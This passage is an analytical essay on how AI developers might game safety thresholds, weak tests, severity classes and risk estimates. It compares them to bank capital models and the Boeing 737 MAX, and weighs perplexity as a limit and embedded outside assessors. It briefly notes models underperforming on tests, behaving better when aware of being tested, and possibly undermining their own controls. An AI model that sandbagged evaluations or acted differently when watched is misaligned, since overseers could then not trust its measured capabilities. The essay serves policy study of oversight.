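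Loans made under the banks' own models had higher default and loss rates, yet banks had to hold significantly less capital against them. Behn and colleagues also found higher interest rates on these loans, which suggests the banks knew about the extra risk and charged for it. The reform lowered large banks' capital requirements, and these banks expanded their lending at the expense of smaller banks that had not adopted it. The researchers concluded that simpler rules may work better when complex ones are too difficult to apply.

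Both studies examine losses that happen often enough to expose a bad estimate. A trading bank's daily estimate can be checked about 250 times a year. AI developers estimating the chance of a catastrophe would have at least as much freedom as the banks had, with almost no record to check their estimates against.

### The severity class of the Boeing 737 MAX's MCAS

Under a severity-first rule, a developer has more to gain by moving a harm into a lower severity class, which it can do without changing the expected loss. For example, a cyberattack that does $60 billion of damage in each of two countries causes a $120 billion loss, but a developer that counts it as two incidents stays below a $100 billion limit.

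In aviation, Boeing gave a hazard on the 737 MAX too low a severity class. The aircraft's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software that could automatically push the nose down. It played a central role in crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia that killed 346 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had classed unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", on the assumption that pilots would recognise and correct the problem.

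The FAA's next class, "hazardous", would have required such a failure to be 100 times rarer. "Catastrophic" would have required it to be 10,000 times rarer and ruled out any design in which a single failure could cause it. MCAS relied on a single sensor measuring the angle of the oncoming air, so a catastrophic rating would have required a different design. This reliance was the first safety issue the FAA listed when it reviewed the aircraft after the crashes.

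The FAA also commissioned an international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, which published *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* in October 2019. According to Reuters, the panel found that the documents submitted to the FAA did not evaluate MCAS "as a complete and integrated function". AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* adds that Boeing did not fully describe when the system activated or how strongly it could push the nose down. The panel also found that Boeing had not consistently updated its hazard assessments as the design changed.

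These findings don't establish that anyone chose the class to avoid the stricter requirements. A company under pressure could get the same result by failing to revisit a class it assigned to an earlier, milder design. AI developers could easily repeat this mistake, because they can give a model new tools or many more users after deciding how much harm it could do.

### Weak tests and convenient thresholds

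A company facing a capability gate can test the model badly, choose a favourable test or move the threshold. Bad testing takes little effort. Evaluators might give the model too few attempts, poor instructions or weak tools, and then accurately report a low score. Models may also underperform on tests.

Choosing among tests can have a large effect even if each test is fair. Suppose the threshold is 0.70, a model's true score is 0.72, and each test has random errors with a standard deviation of 0.03. One test has about a 25% chance of putting the model below the threshold. If the company runs five independent tests and relies on the lowest score, that chance rises to 77%.

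The third way to game a rule is to change the threshold late. OpenAI began rewriting its framework as one of its models reached the highest level, and clauses about careless competitors let companies relax their requirements after seeing what rivals have done. Either change may be justified, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the company had a good reason or just found the change convenient.

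A threshold can also stop working without any gaming. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ operations, the compute threshold in California's SB 53. Algorithms had improved so fast that some of the most capable models in the world fell below it. Since June, Anthropic has asked lawmakers to lower the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵.

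### Whether perplexity could serve as a limit

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large body of text. If *q* is the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, then over *n* tokens

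loss = −(ln q₁ + ln q₂ + … + ln qₙ) / n

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

Pachocki wanted companies to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to promise not to cross each limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One number would summarise a broad range of abilities, and it would not reach a maximum score as quickly as ordinary tests do. Companies could also measure it before reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that may bring its own risks.

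Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called pretraining loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that it leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. 机器之心 gives the figures for four OpenAI models, with capability measured on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests:

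| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

If companies had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, the limit would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Three Claude models with almost the same loss likewise ranged from 130 to 140.5 on the index.

Kaplan's second objection is that the measure is easy to game. A developer could change how it adjusts the learning rate near the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or let the format of the test text drift from that of the training text. Any of these could make the loss look worse without harming the finished model. Customers don't buy a model for its pretraining loss, so a worse figure does the company almost no harm. Kaplan argued that a company could get a worse score on a broad capability index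 only by making a worse product or lying about it.

That comparison is a little too favourable to the index, because a company can also under-test a good product. But auditors can catch weak testing by repeating the tests with better tools, while a change made during pretraining may be hard to undo.

The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning on smaller models. They might also move some ordinary text prediction into that later stage, where it would not count towards the limit. Kaplan thinks this could be more dangerous, because intense training on a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. In Anthropic's automated checks of four recent models, the larger ones misbehaved less. Misbehaviour scores fell from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Claude Fable 5.2. The evidence is preliminary, and Fable 5.2 also showed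 the most awareness of being tested, which may have improved its behaviour.

Independent forecasters accepted much of this but still supported a limit. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of gaming. A company could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any test text containing a Z, so its perplexity on that text would be infinite. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might struggle to decide whether a new way of splitting text into tokens was gaming or ordinary research. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that different ways of splitting text produce different scores, which makes companies hard to compare.

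Larsen and colleagues consider perplexity harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because it is at least a concrete measurement. They would want technical auditors to read the training code and data, and a third party to judge disputes. They also worry that companies would keep discovering better methods that the limit stopped them from using, then advance very quickly if the limit were lifted or broken.

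Even a limit that nobody gamed would only partly slow progress. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* found that among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier (range 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this would hold for the leading companies' models, especially if a limit led them to put more effort into later training.

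Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add broad capability tests, tests of whether models can escape monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures would be harder to game if each were a separate gate, because a developer would have to skew all of them. If developers averaged them into one score, skewing the easiest one could be enough.

### What outside assessors can check

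Outside assessors are most useful for checking capability gates, because they can repeat a test with better tools or choose one the company did not prepare for. They are much less useful for checking the estimated probability of a rare catastrophe. They can question the reasoning behind B's 1 in 10,000, but they have no better record of past disasters to compare it with than the company does.

Assessors also need enough access to know what to question. The FAA was the 737 MAX's outside regulator, but it had delegated much of the work to Boeing. AVweb's *Review Panel* reports that an international panel found the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to assess it independently.

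In November 2026, OpenAI announced its first embedded assessors, outsiders who work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Two of the projects show how they differ from an ordinary test before release:

- Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months checking whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will look at training, tests and internal use, and ask whether the relevant reasoning would be detectable.
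- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says it wants to find out how well those tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

Transluce's project is directly relevant to gaming because a weak test is one of the easiest ways to get through a capability gate. Apollo Research also secured the right to explain publicly what limited its work, so readers should be able to tell whether it found no problems only because its investigation was narrow.

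The access is narrower than the "employee-like access" that chief executive Sam Altman promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who contacts them and is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

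Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment. The limits on conversations matter because employees are often the ones who know that a test was weak or that managers preferred a more convenient one.

### Fixing thresholds early and publishing the reasoning

A company that fixes its threshold, test and number of attempts before training can't choose them to suit the result. In the example with five tests, it would have to name the one that counts, and the chance of wrongly passing would fall from 77% back to 25%. Outsiders can also check the result much more easily if the company publishes the exact procedure.

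This remedy helps severity-first rules most. Capability tests become too easy and need replacing, so a company will often have a legitimate reason to change a capability threshold. But the harm from losing a power grid for a month doesn't change with each new model. A regulator could publish a list of harms and their classes, with rules for when several losses count as one incident, and companies would have little reason to revise the list. Companies would still have to review which harms a changed model could cause.

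Publishing the reasoning behind a risk estimate helps most when the rule multiplies likelihood by severity. If a developer publishes each probability and loss, a critic can replace one figure and recalculate the total. The critic can't do this if the developer publishes only the total, such as $100 million. Published reasoning also helps with an overall judgement such as Anthropic's, as METR's reviews have shown, but readers can only dispute the argument because there is no formula to recalculate.

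Publishing the steps can also expose a severity class that doesn't match the design. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* records that, after the 737 MAX crashes, discussions with the board led Boeing to write a document explaining how its hazard assessments for the whole aircraft fitted with those for each system. It also explained how Boeing checked these assessments against an analysis that started from individual failures. An AI developer could similarly run one analysis starting from the catastrophe and another starting from each safeguard that might fail, then compare the results. Some details of biological or cyber risks are too dangerous to publish, so outside assessors would have to check those.

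### Penalties for estimates that prove too low

Basel regulators tried to discourage underreporting by raising the capital multiplier from three to as much as four for banks whose losses often exceeded their reported value at risk. Suppose a bank's true ten-day value at risk is $1 billion. If it reports honestly, it needs $3 billion of capital. If it reports $700 million, it needs $2.1 billion, or $2.8 billion with the highest multiplier. The bank still gains by underreporting unless regulators also reject its model or impose other penalties.

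They would have plenty of evidence. If trading results follow a bell curve, a bank that reports 70% of its true value at risk should have about 13 losses a year above the reported figure, instead of two or three. But a bank that is short of capital today may still underreport because, as Begley and colleagues note, the penalty comes later, when raising capital may be cheaper, and may never come if markets stay calm.

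*Banks Next Top Model* (2022) models how a regulator should set capital requirements and penalties together so that reporting risk honestly is a bank's best option. A bank that reports low risk gets a lower capital requirement now but may face a higher penalty later.

For AI, penalties help limits on expected loss more than they help other kinds of rule, and mainly when harms are frequent. Release A has a 10% chance of causing harm each year, so regulators would soon learn whether its developer had been too optimistic. Suppose a developer reports a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of a $1 trillion loss, when the true chance is 1 in 1,000, and saves $50 million a year on safeguards. If regulators can fine the developer only after a catastrophe, the fine must be at least $50 billion to cancel the gain. A company that had just caused $1 trillion of damage probably could not pay it.

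Regulators could instead penalise errors in the figures used to calculate the final estimate. If a developer claims that 1 in 1,000 attempts gets past its filters, testers who make 3,000 attempts should succeed about three times. If they succeed 30 times, the regulator can fine the developer and correct the risk estimate before anyone is harmed.
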